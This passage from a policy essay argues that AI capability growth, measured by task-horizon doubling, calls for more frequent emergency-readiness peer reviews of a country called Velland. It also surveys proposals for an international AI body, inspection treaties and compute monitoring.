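EPREV's wait of two to four years before a follow-up suits evacuation routes around a nuclear plant, which may hardly change in that time. AI systems change much faster. One common measure is the task horizon, the length of task, in the time it would take a skilled person, that a model can complete at a given rate of success. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put its doubling time at about four months, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At that rate, the follow-up would come 6 to 12 doublings after the mission:

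24 months ÷ 4 = 6 doublings, or 64 times the original horizon

48 months ÷ 4 = 12 doublings, or 4,096 times

A model that could do a four-hour task when the reviewers first came would be able to do about six weeks' work by the earlier date and about eight years' work by the later one. The slower trend that METR, an American research organisation, measured between 2019 and 2025 gives less dramatic but still large numbers:

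| Time since the mission | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |
| 48 months | 4,096 times | 116 times |

Preparation and publication are also slow. Under EPREV's timetable, the two sides agree on the scope at least six months before the mission, and the public may wait another six months after it for the report. By then, the horizon would have doubled three times since the scope was agreed.

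These figures are rough. The measure is based mostly on software tasks, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. Nobody knows whether the trend will last for another twelve doublings. A horizon 64 times as long also does not make a model 64 times as dangerous, and a hospital's paper forms work equally well however capable the model is. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate more loosely that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, which would mean one to eight cycles before the follow-up.

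Even the slowest of these estimates makes four years too long for the parts of a review that depend on what models can do. Velland could keep the full follow-up at two years and repeat the notification and shutdown tests every six months. If three people came for two days each time, this would take 12 person-days a year, compared with 144 for the main mission. The terms of reference could also list events that call for an earlier visit:

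- The developer begins using a model, even internally, that passes an agreed capability threshold.
- A real incident takes more than 24 hours to reach the contact point.
- One AI supplier comes to serve more than half of the country's hospitals.
- Data-centre capacity grows by half since the last visit.
- The government moves the power to order a shutdown to another office.

A proposal from OpenAI's leaders could supply the first trigger. They want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI suggested setting these thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Perplexity is convenient because one number can describe very different models. But the developer would do the measuring,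 and perplexity does not measure whether a model can break into a hospital's computer systems.

The secretariat should announce when one of these events has occurred, so that no government has to accuse Velland. The idea comes from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who propose that unusual computer use automatically trigger an inspection. They note that states have tended not to request special inspections of a country with a powerful protector. Velland could still turn the reviewers away, but other governments would know that a visit was due.

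### Proposals for an international AI body

Published proposals for an international AI body mostly concern regulation or inspection, and none of the prominent ones would send peer reviewers to test a government's emergency response. Many use the phrase "IAEA for AI", which is ambiguous because the IAEA does both voluntary reviews and compulsory inspections.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an AI equivalent of the IAEA at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (Kalak, 2026, *Sam Altman calls for "IAEA for AI" at global summit*). In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI governance body led by the United States, with China as a member (The Express Tribune, 2026, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*). Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, also want an international agency, but they object to leaving the technology's direction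 to a few companies or powerful states, so a body led by the United States might not satisfy them.

Two other proposals are more specific. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have suggested compulsory risk assessments before a model's release, independent evaluations and an agency to oversee frontier AI, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. The scientists considered voluntary industry commitments insufficient, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

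Velland's reviewers would examine the country's readiness for an AI emergency, leaving the models themselves to independent evaluators. The incident registry would help a peer review most directly, because the team could sample past incidents from a list that neither the host nor the developer controlled.

Inspection proposals start from a treaty that limits AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used in training and track AI chips to enforce the cap. In the conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. *Article III* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would create an International Superintelligence Agency to verify compliance. *AI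 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and it has a separate verification plan.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that treaties among many states used inspectors from an international institution in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for treaties between two states. For AI, they propose creating a new organisation rather than giving the job to the IAEA. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

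One difficulty they raise affects inspection much more than peer review. The same computers can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Velland's reviewers only have to find out whether the country could stop the system and manage without it. But the reviewers would not notice a secret training run in a warehouse outside the capital.

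Even inspectors with legal powers can lose access. In June 2025, Brundage argued in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that a body with access to the chip supply chain and the largest data centres would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, made a related point, citing the troubles of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors in Iran, Syria and Russia.

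In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for how well they oversee AI. Other governments could then put economic pressure on uncertified countries by refusing imports that rely on their AI. The model borrows from the international bodies for aviation, shipping and combating money laundering. The proposal is older than the others, and no group of governments appears to have adopted it.

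A certifier could use tests like Velland's, but a government that could lose its export markets would have strong reasons to fix the duty roster and equally strong reasons to hide the old telephone number from the reviewers. Velland's mission could begin with one willing host and a dozen borrowed experts, without a treaty or a certificate. A government might host a mission to argue that it needs no inspectors, so the mission report should state plainly that the team did not look for undeclared systems.
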